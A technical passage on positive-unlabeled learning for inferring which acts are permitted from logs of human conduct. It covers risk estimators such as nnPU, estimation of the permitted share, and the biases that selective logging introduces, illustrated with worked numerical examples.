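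$$\hat{R} = \pi\, E_{\log}[\ell_+] + E_{\text{pool}}[\ell_-] - \pi\, E_{\log}[\ell_-]$$

The first term penalizes forbidding logged acts. The second treats the whole pool as forbidden and penalizes every act in it that the classifier permits. This is too harsh, because 80% of the pool is permitted, and the third term takes the excess back off. For three simple rules the firm could adopt, the numbers are:

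| Rule | First term | Second term | Third term | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid only disclosures | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Forbid disclosures and account closures | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Permit everything | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

All three estimates are correct. The first rule makes no mistakes, the second wrongly prohibits 200 closures, and the third wrongly permits 200 disclosures. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the firm can multiply ℓ₊ by 1 − α and ℓ₋ by α throughout, but it then has to retrain whenever α changes.

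*Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) proposed an earlier version with only two varying terms, 2π E_log[ℓ₊] + E_pool[ℓ₋] − π. It equals the three-term version only if ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ always sum to 1. The hinge loss, which is standard for training SVMs, does not meet this condition, so using it in the two-term version adds a penalty for confident classifications of permitted acts. This penalty grows with π.

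Their experiments show the effect when most of the pool is positive, as it usually is with compliance data. They trained classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other nine digits, with π at 0.9. With the hinge loss, the error rate was about 9.9% for every pair because the classifier labeled practically everything positive. A loss that met the condition reduced the error for 0 against 7 to 1.8%. For the firm, the hinge loss would have produced a classifier that permitted practically every act and was still right about 90% of the time. The three-term version, which followed in 2015, subtracts the extra penalty.

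The estimator also assumes that no acts have been removed from the pool. Suppose the firm moves a random half of its permitted acts from the pool to the log but keeps using π = 0.8. The classifier with the lowest estimated risk will then permit only acts whose chance of being permitted, in the firm's conduct as a whole, is above 59%. This makes the classifier too strict, and the mistake is the opposite of dividing by c on separate data. On a task that Wang and colleagues built from small photographs, putting copies of the labeled examples back in the pool raised the estimator's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9%.

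### Why flexible networks drive the estimate below zero

The second and third terms together estimate (1 − π) E_forbidden[ℓ₋], the contribution of forbidden acts to the risk. Because the estimate subtracts an average over one sample from an average over another, it can be negative even though the true value cannot.

A flexible neural network can exploit this. If every record has a timestamp and some free text, no two are identical, and a large enough network can memorize which file each one came from. It then permits all 1,000 logged acts and forbids all 1,000 pool acts. The first two terms are zero and the third is −0.8, so the estimated risk is −0.8, which is lower than a perfect classifier's true risk of zero. But this overfitted network is wrong about 80% of the pool, because it forbids all 800 permitted acts there. If the penalty has no upper limit, the estimate can keep falling indefinitely.

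Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated the problem by training a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The estimated risk on the training data fell below zero and kept going, while the real risk on new digits stopped improving and then rose. Their solution, known as nnPU, replaces a negative contribution from forbidden acts with zero:

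$$\tilde{R} = \pi\, E_{\log}[\ell_+] + \max\{0,\; E_{\text{pool}}[\ell_-] - \pi\, E_{\log}[\ell_-]\}$$

The floor removes the gain from pushing the estimated risk below 0, but it does not by itself penalize memorizing. The network that memorized both files would have an estimated risk of 0, the same as the perfect rule. To counter memorizing, the training procedure checks the bracketed difference on each small batch of data. If the difference is positive, the procedure takes an ordinary training step. If it is negative, the procedure takes a step that raises it, which partly undoes the overfitting on that batch.

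The floor makes the estimator overestimate the risk slightly on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. They tested nnPU on four datasets of images, text and numerical data, with 1,000 labeled positives in each, and it stopped the overfitting on all four. On three, it also beat ordinary training with the same positives and a few hundred labeled negatives, and on the fourth the two methods performed about equally well. So a large unlabeled pool can be more useful than a small collection of confirmed violations, provided that SCAR holds and π is known.

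"Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator" tested nnPU with deliberately wrong values of π, the permitted share. Values that were too low generally did more harm than values that were too high, and on one image dataset, overstating π by 20% gave the best result. The suggested explanation is that a higher π triggers the floor more often, which limits overfitting. This benefit is a side effect of how the network was trained and doesn't justify inflating π, because a higher π also makes the classifier more likely to label behavior as permitted.

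### Picking out acts that are surely forbidden

Two-step methods are older, and many come from work on text classification in the early 2000s. They first search the pool for acts so unlike anything in the log that they are almost certainly forbidden. Then they train an ordinary classifier on the log and these "reliable" forbidden acts. Many versions repeat the training, each time adding the pool acts that the latest classifier rejects to the forbidden examples.

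The *spy* technique decides how different from the logged acts a pool act must be to count as forbidden. The firm hides some of its logged acts in the pool and trains a classifier to tell the log from the pool. The hidden acts, or spies, are known to be permitted, so their scores show how low a permitted act can score. Any pool act that scores below all of them counts as reliably forbidden. Bekker and Davis point out that this needs a fairly large log, because a handful of spies doesn't give a reliable threshold.

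These methods do not need π, and they do not need SCAR either. In its place they rely on two other assumptions:

- *Separability*: some rule available to the learner classifies every act correctly.
- *Smoothness*: similar acts are likely to have the same status.

The method can then work with a log that contains too many routine acts and too few unusual ones, as long as every kind of permitted act has something similar in the log. But if the firm's spies include no closures of dead customers' accounts, and such closures look unlike the rest of the log, the method may take all 200 of them in the pool as reliable examples of forbidden conduct. The second step then trains the classifier on those wrong labels.

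Separability also fails when violations look like compliant acts. Address disclosures that the software files under "account viewed" look exactly like routine acts, so they are never far from the log. A two-step method will permit them, whereas comparing shares would at least lower the score of everything under that heading. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for norms, because small details often decide whether an act is allowed. For example, reading an address to the customer and reading it to the customer's brother may differ in only one field.

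The scores are also hard to use with a cut-off based on how bad each kind of error is. The first step removes ambiguous acts from training, so the classifier learns from an unusually clear-cut sample, and a predicted probability of 90% may not match the actual frequency in the pool.

### What research in 2025 and 2026 adds

Wang and colleagues compared 17 methods published between 2015 and 2024 under the same conditions, and none performed best in every test. On the photograph task, the best method reached 87.1% accuracy after they corrected its pool, 1.2 points ahead of the corrected unbiased estimator from 2015. The gap was larger on a harder set of photographs, where the best method reached 78.8% and the 2015 estimator reached 75.0%. The correction had raised the 2015 estimator's accuracy on the first task by 5.7 points, so matching the method to the way the data were collected mattered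 more there than choosing the newest method.

*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on these estimators by deriving another non-negative one for data in which one class is much rarer than the other and some unlabeled positives are hard to tell from negatives.

A more radical change is to stop training a new classifier for each dataset. In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained one small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to do PU learning in general. It has about 1.23 million parameters and was trained entirely on artificial datasets, which a program generated from random cause-and-effect models. From each dataset, the network received some labeled positives and an unlabeled pool, and it learned to predict the pool's hidden labels. Training took about 15 hours on two graphics processors. The trained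 network can take a new log and pool and return a probability for every act in the pool in a single pass, with no further training.

The design lets unlabeled records influence one another's scores. Networks that make ordinary predictions from tables usually prevent this, because one test case should not affect another. But in PU learning the mix of records in the unlabeled pool is part of the evidence, so Liu and colleagues removed that restriction.

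They tested the network on 20 tasks made from real tables, typically with 200 labeled positives and an unlabeled pool of 400 positives and 400 negatives. Its average AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive above a random negative, was 0.882, compared with 0.841 for the best of the four other methods. Its average accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 78.6% for the runner-up. Its F₁ score, which balances missed positives against false ones, was 0.758, about level with the best alternative's 0.759.

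This is attractive for a firm with a modest log and little expertise, but compliance data may differ from the artificial datasets, which had at most 20 features, between 100 and 300 labeled positives, and at least 10% forbidden examples in the pool. Reddit comments, with roughly 5% violations, fall outside that range. Every artificial dataset also satisfied SCAR, so none of them represented a selective log. The network also doesn't estimate π.

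Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, measured how much that matters using simulated patients, some of whom had an undiagnosed disease. They show that Elkan and Noto's method and the unbiased risk estimator can both be derived from one likelihood function in which the propensity is the same for everyone. When diagnosis did not depend on the patients' features, these two and almost all the other methods they compared reached an AUC of about 0.90. When some kinds of patients were more likely than others to be diagnosed in time, both did much worse than methods that correctly modeled the difference.

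## Estimating how much of the pool is permitted

So far we have assumed the firm knows that π, the permitted share of the pool, is 0.8. A real firm would have to estimate π, and an error in the estimate would shift the line it draws between permitted and forbidden acts.

### Why the log and the pool leave π open

Even under SCAR, any value up to 0.8 fits the random log and the pool. To see why, suppose the firm tries out different values. For each one, it subtracts the permitted acts from the pool, in the log's proportions of three routine acts to one closure, and whatever is left must be forbidden. For the pool of 1,000 acts, that leaves:

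| Value tried for π | Routine acts | Account closures | Address disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 225 | 75 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.9 | −75 | −25 | 200 |

The firm can reject 0.9, because it would make the number of forbidden routine acts negative, but it cannot reject 0.5. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the general argument. If we start from the largest π that fits and reclassify any fraction of the permitted acts as forbidden, evenly across all types, the pool and the log do not change, so no amount of data can show whether the reclassification was right.

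The data do determine the largest value that fits. No remainder is negative as long as π f_log(x) is at most f(x) for every type of act, which gives a ceiling of

$$\pi_{\max} = \min_x \frac{f(x)}{f_{\log}(x)}$$

For the firm, this ceiling is 0.8, from either 0.6/0.75 or 0.2/0.25. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* that almost all existing estimators compute the ceiling in some way and report it as π. This amounts to assuming that as little of the pool is forbidden as the data allow.

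### Is anything always permitted?

Bekker and Davis list four conditions that make the ceiling the true value. The strongest is that the two classes do not overlap, so each type of act, as recorded, is either always permitted or always forbidden. The firm's three kinds of act meet this condition, except when the software files disclosures under "account viewed". The condition can also fail because human norms often depend on things that nobody records, such as why a clerk opened an account.

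A weaker condition is that there is an *anchor set*, a kind of act that is certainly permitted and makes up a reasonable share of permitted conduct. If closures are always permitted, they are enough to estimate the permitted share of the pool as 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, however much the other headings mix permitted and forbidden acts.

An anchor only has to be safe in its recorded context, which matters because few acts, if any, are permitted in every context. Saying hello during an exam breaks the rules, and resetting a password is a violation if the caller is an impostor. "Password reset, caller passed the identity check, ticket open" is therefore a much better candidate than "password reset". Each extra field makes the anchor safer but leaves fewer records in it, and an anchor with ten records gives a very rough estimate.

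Some norms define anchors explicitly. If company policy lets staff refund anything under $20 without giving a reason, such refunds are permitted by definition. For norms about purpose or honesty, there may be no anchors. A clerk who views an account out of curiosity can leave a record that matches a legitimate one in every field, so any type of account view may contain violations. Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem in marketing, where no set of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain.

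Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, relax the anchor condition further. They require only a function of the recorded features that takes its lowest value on all forbidden acts and a higher value, on average, on permitted ones. They call this "separability", but Bekker and Davis recommend the clearer name *positive function*. Safe acts can then be identified by, say, a high weighted score over twenty fields instead of one particular combination of entries. This makes safe acts easier to find, but some must still exist.

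The weakest of the four conditions, *irreducibility*, requires that the distribution of forbidden acts not contain the distribution of permitted acts as a component. Every type of act may then include violations, as long as their share gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centers, where the curve for the known class is at least as wide as the other. If forbidden refunds tend to be larger than permitted ones, with the same spread, a refund of any size might be forbidden, but the chance shrinks toward zero as the amount falls. If forbidden refunds have the wider spread, perhaps because fraudsters also make tiny test refunds, violations become common at both extremes and their share never approaches zero in between, so irreducibility fails.

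Irreducibility is therefore plausible for norms that depend on something the records show, such as an amount or whether a room is occupied, but much less plausible for norms about purpose or consent. The firm can't check irreducibility from the log and the pool because, as Yao and colleagues note, it would need a sample of forbidden acts. Even if irreducibility holds, an estimate may approach the true value arbitrarily slowly unless there is an actual anchor.

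### How the estimators find the ceiling

Elkan and Noto's estimator works on a single set of acts, such as the firm's 1,000 acts, of which 800 were permitted and a supervisor logged a random half of those 800. It averages g(x), the predicted chance that an act was logged, over logged acts that the firm held back from training. If permitted and forbidden acts never share a type, g(x) for every permitted act equals c, the chance that a permitted act is logged, so the average is also c. Dividing the logged fraction of all acts by c gives π, the fraction that is permitted. For the firm, π is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

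The average is very sensitive to overlap. With disclosures filed under "account viewed", g is 0.375 for that heading and 0.5 for closures. The average over the 400 logged acts is 0.406, and the estimate of π rises to 0.98, which would mean that almost nothing is forbidden. A variant uses the largest g instead of the average and gets the correct 0.8, because closures are still an anchor. But if g is noisy, its largest value will probably be too high, which makes the estimate of π too low.

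Bekker and Davis's method, Tree Induction for c Estimation (TIcE), estimates c from groups of acts instead of single scores. Under SCAR, the logged fraction of any group can exceed c only by chance, because at most the whole group is permitted. A decision tree splits the acts by their recorded fields and searches for the group with the highest logged fraction, here closures, with 100 of 200 logged. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) extends the search in a version called ExTIcE. ExTIcE is slow, but it stays accurate when many forbidden acts look exactly like permitted ones, provided the two overlap little or not at all in some region.

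Ramaswamy and colleagues' kernel method automates the subtraction in the table above. It represents each collection of records by its average position in a space of similarity features. For each candidate π, it subtracts the log's share from the pool and measures how far the remainder is from anything a real collection of acts could produce. With perfect data and a suitable positive function, that distance is zero up to the true π and grows as π increases past that value. With real data the change is never that sharp, so the method estimates π as the value where the distance passes a threshold or starts to rise steeply.

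Another family of methods scales the log's distribution by π and chooses the π that fits the pool's distribution most closely. This overestimates π when forbidden acts share headings with permitted ones, so later versions penalize any π that would make the scaled log exceed the pool. The penalty only brings the estimate down to the ceiling, the largest π that avoids such an excess, and this can still be too high. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) therefore overstates the penalty's effect when it credits it with removing the systematic overestimation.

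Most of these methods struggle with images or free text. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, reduce every record to one number, the score of a classifier that distinguishes log records from pool acts. They take the records that score above some threshold, the "top bin", and divide the share of the pool in the bin by the share of the log in it. Suppose the bin holds 200 of the firm's 1,000 log records and 170 of its 1,000 pool acts. The estimate is 0.17/0.20 = 0.85. This is 0.05 too high because ten of the 170 pool acts are violations. A higher threshold might exclude them, but the ratio in a very small bin can be far off by chance. A bin with four log records and two pool acts, for example, would give 0.5. *Best-bin estimation* therefore adds a margin of error to each ratio, larger for smaller bins, and picks the threshold with the lowest total.

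Garg and colleagues also tested a version that alternates between estimating π and retraining the classifier. In each round it discards the most permitted-looking pool acts, in the proportion it has just estimated, and treats the rest as forbidden. These are the average errors when the true share was 0.5:

| Estimator | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkan–Noto average | 0.080 | 0.192 | 0.120 |
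| TIcE | 0.056 | 0.251 | not tested |
| Kernel embedding (KM2) | 0.029 | 0.168 | not tested |
| DEDPUL | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Best bin | 0.032 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
| Best bin with retraining | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

The Elkan–Noto, DEDPUL and plain best-bin figures make those methods look better than they would in practice, because Garg and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the true labels was highest, which a firm without labeled violations can't do. The version with retraining didn't use the true labels this way, but it still depends on a good classifier. With a simpler network on the same photographs, its error was 0.225, against 0.138 for DEDPUL.

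The ranking looks different on ordinary tabular data. In an earlier comparison on 11 datasets, Bekker and Davis found KM2 and TIcE the most accurate, although KM2 was so slow that they could run it only on small subsets of the data. That comparison is probably the better guide for a log with a dozen fields per record.

All of these estimates apply to one pool. If the firm knows π for head office, it can estimate π for a branch with a shortcut from Mielniczuk and colleagues, provided that permitted acts look the same in both places and forbidden acts do too. In the space of similarity features, the log and the two pools then lie on a straight line, and a pool's distance from the log is proportional to its share of forbidden acts. If 20% of head office's pool is forbidden and the branch's pool is twice as far from the log, 40% of the branch's pool is forbidden. The method's guaranteed margin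 of error grows with 1/(1 − π), so, other things being equal, it is four times as wide when 95% of head office's acts are permitted as when 80% are.

### Selective logging lowers the estimate, overlap raises it

Let p(x) be the true chance that an act of type x is permitted. The share of type x among permitted acts is p(x)f(x)/π, and selective logging multiplies that by e(x)/c. Dividing the pool's share by the log's share and taking the smallest result gives

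$$\pi_{\max} = \frac{\pi\, c}{\max_x\,[\,e(x)\,p(x)\,]}$$

Under SCAR, e(x) is c everywhere, and an anchor has p(x) = 1. The denominator is then c and the ceiling equals π.

The firm's actual log violates SCAR. Staff log 49% of routine acts, while c, the average rate for permitted acts, is only 0.375, so the formula gives a ceiling of 0.8 × 0.375/0.49 = 0.61. Dividing routine acts' share of the pool by their share of the log gives the same number, 0.6/0.98. Routine acts are overrepresented in the log, so the log must be scaled down further to fit inside the pool. Selective logging can't make the ceiling too high as long as staff log some violation-free type of act at the average rate or more.

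Overlap has the opposite effect. If the software misfiles 89 of the 200 disclosures in the random log, 67 as routine acts and 22 as closures, both headings become about 10% forbidden, and no other heading has a smaller forbidden share. The ceiling then rises to 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. Yao and colleagues write the same result as π + (1 − π)β, where β is the fraction of forbidden acts that are distributed exactly like permitted ones. Here β is 89/200 = 0.445, so the formula also gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.445 = 0.89.

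Zhu and colleagues ran four estimators on ten tasks designed to violate irreducibility, and the average error was an overestimate in 37 of the 40 cases.

A firm may well have both problems. If 10% of routine acts were forbidden and staff also logged 49% of the permitted ones, the estimate would be 0.68. With somewhat more overlap or less selective logging, the two errors would cancel, and the firm would get exactly 0.8 even though its log was still unrepresentative.

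### What a wrong π does to the classifier

If staff log a type of act at the average rate, its score is p(x) times the estimated π divided by the true π, which is 0.8 here. With an estimate of 0.61, a type that is permitted 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.61/0.8 = 0.46, so a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 labels it forbidden. With an estimate of 0.89, a type that is permitted only 46% of the time scores 0.51, so the classifier labels it permitted.

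Even with a cut-off of 90%, an estimate of 0.89 lets the classifier allow types of act in which almost one in five is a violation. The safest type scores exactly 1, because 0.89 is the ceiling, which is defined as the estimate that gives that type a score of 1. The scores therefore don't show that 10% of the acts of that type are violations.

A wrong π also distorts the firm's view of how well the classifier works. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) derives the size of the distortion. Let T be the share of permitted acts that a rule permits, and W the share of forbidden acts that it permits. If the firm uses π̂ in place of π, its estimate of W is off by

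$$\hat{W} - W = \frac{\pi - \hat{\pi}}{1 - \hat{\pi}}\,(T - W)$$

The rule that forbids whatever the software files as a disclosure is perfect when filing is correct, so T is 1 and W is 0. But if the firm uses the selective log and estimates the permitted share at 0.61, the rule will appear to permit 48% of forbidden acts. With the misfiled disclosures, the rule permits 89 of the 200 forbidden acts, but the estimate of 0.89 makes it look perfect. An estimate that is too high is therefore especially dangerous, because it makes the classifier too lax and hides the violations it lets through.

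Dividing by 1 − π̂ makes this worse when most conduct is acceptable, as it usually is. If 95% of comments on a forum comply and the moderators assume 96%, their estimate of W can be off by as much as 25 percentage points.

### Estimating π when every type of act includes violations

Yao and colleagues try to correct the overestimate using only the log and the pool. Their practical method, *regrouping*, adds to the log copies of the 10% of pool acts that look most like it, then runs an ordinary estimator on the enlarged log. Some of the copied acts are violations, so the enlarged log represents a broader class, and the remaining forbidden acts no longer overlap that class everywhere. In their illustration, regrouping lowers the estimate from 0.7 to about 0.5, which is the true share.

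Zhu and colleagues object that the practical method also lowers the estimate when irreducibility holds and the original estimate was right. A firm can't tell whether irreducibility holds, so it can't tell whether regrouping will help. Even when irreducibility failed in their experiments, regrouping made DEDPUL less accurate on eight of the ten tasks.

Their own method needs an upper limit, from outside information, on how often some type of act is permitted. Suppose auditors check 200 acts filed as routine, the firm's safest heading, and find that 20 are really disclosures. The firm can then multiply the ceiling of 0.89 by 0.9, the share that really were routine, and recover 0.80. When the limit varies from one type of act to another, the method randomly discards pool acts according to the limits, estimates π on the rest and multiplies by the fraction it kept. A limit that is too cautious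 still helps. If the firm were sure only that at least 5% of acts under its safest headings are violations, it would get 0.84, closer to the truth than 0.89. The method lowered the error in 38 of the 40 combinations of estimator and task.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two recorded features, such as the hour of the call and the customer's region, are unrelated to each other among forbidden acts. For each candidate π, the firm subtracts that share of permitted acts from the pool and checks whether the two features are unrelated in the remainder. If π is too low, the remainder still contains permitted acts, and this mixture makes the features look related when permitted and forbidden acts differ in both.

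Hirose and colleagues broke irreducibility on purpose by moving 20% of the positive examples into the negative class. Across four datasets, their method's average error ranged from 0.013 to 0.053, compared with 0.027 to 0.152 for KM2, 0.043 to 0.117 for DEDPUL, and 0.063 to 0.110 for Elkan and Noto's method. The comparison favored their method because they had also constructed the data to satisfy its assumption. On unmodified data, their method's errors ranged from 0.018 to 0.050 after they used the true labels to find suitable pairs of features.

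The firm can test the assumption on unlabeled data, which is an advantage over irreducibility. When two features had a correlation of 0.2 within a class, the test detected it 57% of the time with 500 records in each sample and 99% of the time with 2,000. For norms, though, the assumption may often fail, because forbidden conduct is usually a mixture of different violations. If clerks disclose addresses by phone during the day and look up their relatives online at night, the hour and the channel are related among forbidden acts, even if they are unrelated within each kind of violation.

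### One value or a range

If auditors can recognize violations, the firm may not need any of these estimators. It can have the auditors check 200 acts drawn at random from the whole pool. If they find 40 violations, the estimated permitted share is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.86. Forty violations are far too few to train a good classifier, but they are enough to estimate this share, and the estimate does not depend on SCAR or irreducibility. Setting π by hand, as in some robotics experiments, is reasonable only if the result hardly changes across the plausible values of π.

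If the firm rescales scores, it can easily check how the range for π affects its verdicts, because each score is proportional to π. The type that is 60% permitted scores between 0.56 and 0.64 over the audited range, so the firm permits it whichever value is right. The type that is 46% permitted scores between 0.43 and 0.49 and stays forbidden. If a type's verdict differs between the two ends of the range, the firm can refer it to a person. Averaging over the range would hide these cases, because it gives the same verdict as a single estimate in the middle. The unbiased risk estimator and nnPU need π during training, so with either method the firm has to train one classifier for each end.

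A single estimate of the permitted share is enough for ranking acts, or when few acts score near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, a range is much more informative. Any type of act whose true permitted rate is between about 84% and 97% gets different verdicts under estimates of 0.74 and 0.86, and a lot of ordinary conduct may fall in that band. A system that has to decide without a person can use the low end of the range if wrongly permitting acts is the greater danger, but it will then forbid more acts that are allowed.

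The range covers only uncertainty about π. With the firm's actual log, closures of dead customers' accounts score between 0.07 and 0.09 across the audited range, so the classifier would forbid them even if the firm knew π exactly.

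## When a log of human conduct is a random sample of what is permitted

The classifier labels closures of dead customers' accounts as forbidden because staff record only 3% of them, compared with 49% of routine acts. SCAR requires those two figures to be equal. The chance that an act is logged can still depend on something unrelated to the act, such as which days the supervisor works, if staff do the same mix of things every day. Records of conduct seldom meet this requirement unless somebody has sampled them at random. Bekker and Davis attribute the assumption's popularity to its convenience, since it turns PU learning into ordinary classification.

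The damage is easy to calculate. Let p(x) again be the true chance that an act of type x is permitted. If the firm knows π but its log is selective, comparing shares gives the act a score of

$$p(x) \times \frac{e(x)}{c}$$

Closures are always permitted, so their score is 0.03 / 0.375 = 0.08. With a cut-off of one half, the classifier labels 400 of the pool's 1,000 acts as forbidden. These are the 200 disclosures and the 200 closures, so half of the acts it labels as forbidden are in fact permitted.

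Routine acts score 0.49 / 0.375 = 1.31, which should at least alert the firm to a problem, because no probability exceeds 1. But if the firm estimates π from the same log, it gets no such warning, because the estimate is 0.61 and routine acts score exactly 1. Closures then score 0.06.

More records of the same kind don't help, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of records. With 1,000 records, chance typically moves the score for closures by about 0.02 in either direction. With a million, it moves the score by less than 0.001, so the firm only becomes more certain of the wrong answer. Closures would pass a cut-off of 0.5 only if staff logged 21% of them instead of 3%, and a cut-off of 0.9 only if staff logged 43%, which is almost the rate for routine acts.

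Selective logging also causes wrongful permission. Suppose only 40% of the acts under some heading are permitted, and staff log those permitted acts at the same 49% rate. The heading scores 0.4 × 1.31 = 0.52 and passes. This error goes away if the firm estimates π from the log and the most heavily logged kind of act contains no violations, because no score can then exceed the true p(x). The remaining errors are all wrongful prohibitions.

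### Logs that come close

The surest way to get a random sample is to draw one. Suppose an auditor picks acts at random from everything staff did, reviews them, and logs the ones that pass. If the reviews are correct, every permitted act had the same chance of selection. (The acts that fail are confirmed violations, and the firm should obviously use those too.)

Drawing at random from acts that managers have approved is less safe, because managers may send back acts that were permitted. Suppose they approve all 600 routine acts but send back half of the 200 closures because of missing paperwork. Closures then make up 100 of the 700 approved acts, and a random sample reproduces that share. Their score is 0.8 × 0.143 / 0.2 = 0.57, which passes a cut-off of 0.5 but fails one of 0.9.

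A rulebook can also supply a random sample. If it lists 400 approved transaction types, the firm can draw 100 of them at random and compare them with a catalog of all 500 types its software can perform. SCAR then holds with c = 0.25 if the approved list is complete. The worked examples in a training manual would not be a random sample, because their authors choose typical or instructive ones.

Ordinary conduct comes closest to SCAR when people in a narrow context choose freely among equally useful acts. Suppose clerks may check a caller's identity by asking for a date of birth, a postcode or the amount of the last payment. If all three take the same time, clerks should use each of them fairly often, and a fourth question that nobody asks is suspect. Even then, if the software shows the date of birth first, most clerks will probably ask for that, which would bias the sample.

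A log can be a random sample of what is permitted within each context even when it is badly skewed overall. Suppose that, for dead customers, the firm's log has 20 closures and no payouts, while the pool has 200 closures and 50 payouts to relatives without a court order, which are forbidden. Within this context π is 0.8, and closures make up the whole log and 80% of the pool, so their score is 0.8 × 1 / 0.8 = 1. Twenty records are also enough to make the missing payouts suspicious. If payouts were permitted and staff logged them as readily as closures, the chance of seeing none would be 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 1%. However, the firm needs a separate π for each context.

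### Permitted acts that people leave undone

An act appears in the log only if somebody does it and somebody else records it. If the unlabeled pool consists of what staff actually did, their habits affect both the log and the pool, and the effects cancel out. They don't cancel out if the pool comes from a planner, a written list or a different population. In that case, anything that makes people avoid a permitted act also makes that act look more like a violation.

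People often avoid an act because it is pointless. Suppose a household robot is allowed to reach the kitchen through the hall or the guest room, but not through the nursery while the baby sleeps. A planner proposes 500 routes through the hall, 400 through the guest room and 100 through the nursery, so π is 0.9. The family nearly always takes the hall because it is shorter, and only 2% of recorded trips go through the guest room. The guest room route therefore scores 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.045, barely above the nursery route's score of zero.

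One way to reduce this bias is to compare what people did only with acts that would have served them at least as well. Kim, Swamy and colleagues do roughly this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), by learning constraints that rule out highly rewarding behavior the expert passed up. They warn that these constraints are still usually too strict and tend to forbid everything the expert did not do, so they use demonstrations of many different tasks. For example, someone who has to fetch towels from the guest room shows that visitors may enter it. Some methods accept the strictness and treat all unseen behavior as unsafe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes this approach because the learner may do very badly on new tasks.

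Other permitted acts are rare because the situations that call for them are rare. For example, a driver may cross a solid line to let an ambulance through. Engineers will want many emergencies in a simulated pool, so suppose these crossings make up a tenth of the pool but only one in 10,000 recorded maneuvers. Their score would then be below 0.001, and a car that relied on the classifier would block the ambulance.

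Emergencies can also make a classifier too lax. Suppose a hospital lets doctors open any patient's file in an emergency, and its log contains cases that a review board cleared, most of which were emergencies. If no field marks the emergency, the classifier treats every opening of another doctor's patient file as the same kind of act. If only 30% of these openings are justified, but the justified ones appear in the log at three times the average rate, each opening gets a score of 0.9 instead of 0.3.

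Caution biases the log more subtly. People who are unsure where the limit is tend to stay well away from it, so the permitted acts closest to the limit are the least likely to be logged. PU researchers model this pattern using the *probabilistic gap*, which is the probability that an act is permitted minus the probability that it is forbidden. They assume that a permitted act's propensity to be logged rises with this gap.

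For example, suppose a company restricts gifts from suppliers. Pens are always acceptable, lunches are acceptable 80% of the time, and concert tickets 60% of the time, depending on details that nobody records. The gaps are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. If the chance of an acceptable gift reaching the log is half the gap, the company gets this:

| Gift | Truly permitted | Chance of reaching the log if permitted | Score, with π estimated from the log |
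|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lunch | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Concert ticket | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The ranking is correct, as Bekker and Davis prove it always is under this assumption. But a cut-off of one half now forbids lunches and tickets, although most of both are acceptable. The classifier has in effect learned the employees' safety margin instead of the rule. If employees then follow the classifier, next year's log will contain no lunches.

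Bekker and Davis consider the pattern natural in many applications, since diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. It is less reliable for norms, because some people document borderline acts more carefully to protect themselves. A kind of act that is permitted 40% of the time but logged at twice the average rate scores 0.8, so the bias here causes forbidden acts to be classified as permitted, and the ranking of acts may also be wrong.

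This method can wrongly prohibit lawful minority customs because the majority supplies most of the records. Suppose a company lets staff exchange a public holiday for a religious one. Exchanges make up 1% of leave requests in the office that provides the log, but 5% in the pool, which covers the whole country. If π is 0.95, exchanges score 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.19. Drawing the log and the pool from the same office would remove this bias, although a small log might still contain no exchanges by chance. These wrongful prohibitions affect only the people who keep the custom, and they would barely change an overall accuracy figure.

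### Permitted acts that leave no record

Recording and filtering can bias the result even when the pool consists of real conduct. Clerks may discuss a customer's illness when they arrange payment relief, but a privacy team may delete calls that mention health. The classifier then learns that illness is a forbidden subject. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski (2026) note in *PU classification under Non-SCAR* that very active customers are the most likely to leave positive ratings, so a firm that logs only the service customers have praised will have few records of what staff do for people who seldom call.

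Filters that keep violations out of the log can do the same kind of harm. Suppose 5% of the acceptable comments on a forum contain a swear word, and a profanity filter removes 80% of those from the log. Comments with swear words then score 0.2 / 0.96 = 0.21, even if all of them are acceptable. Stricter filtering leaves fewer hidden violations in the log but also makes the log more selective. The forum could cancel the bias by filtering the pool in the same way, but the classifier would then learn much less about the comments the filter removes.

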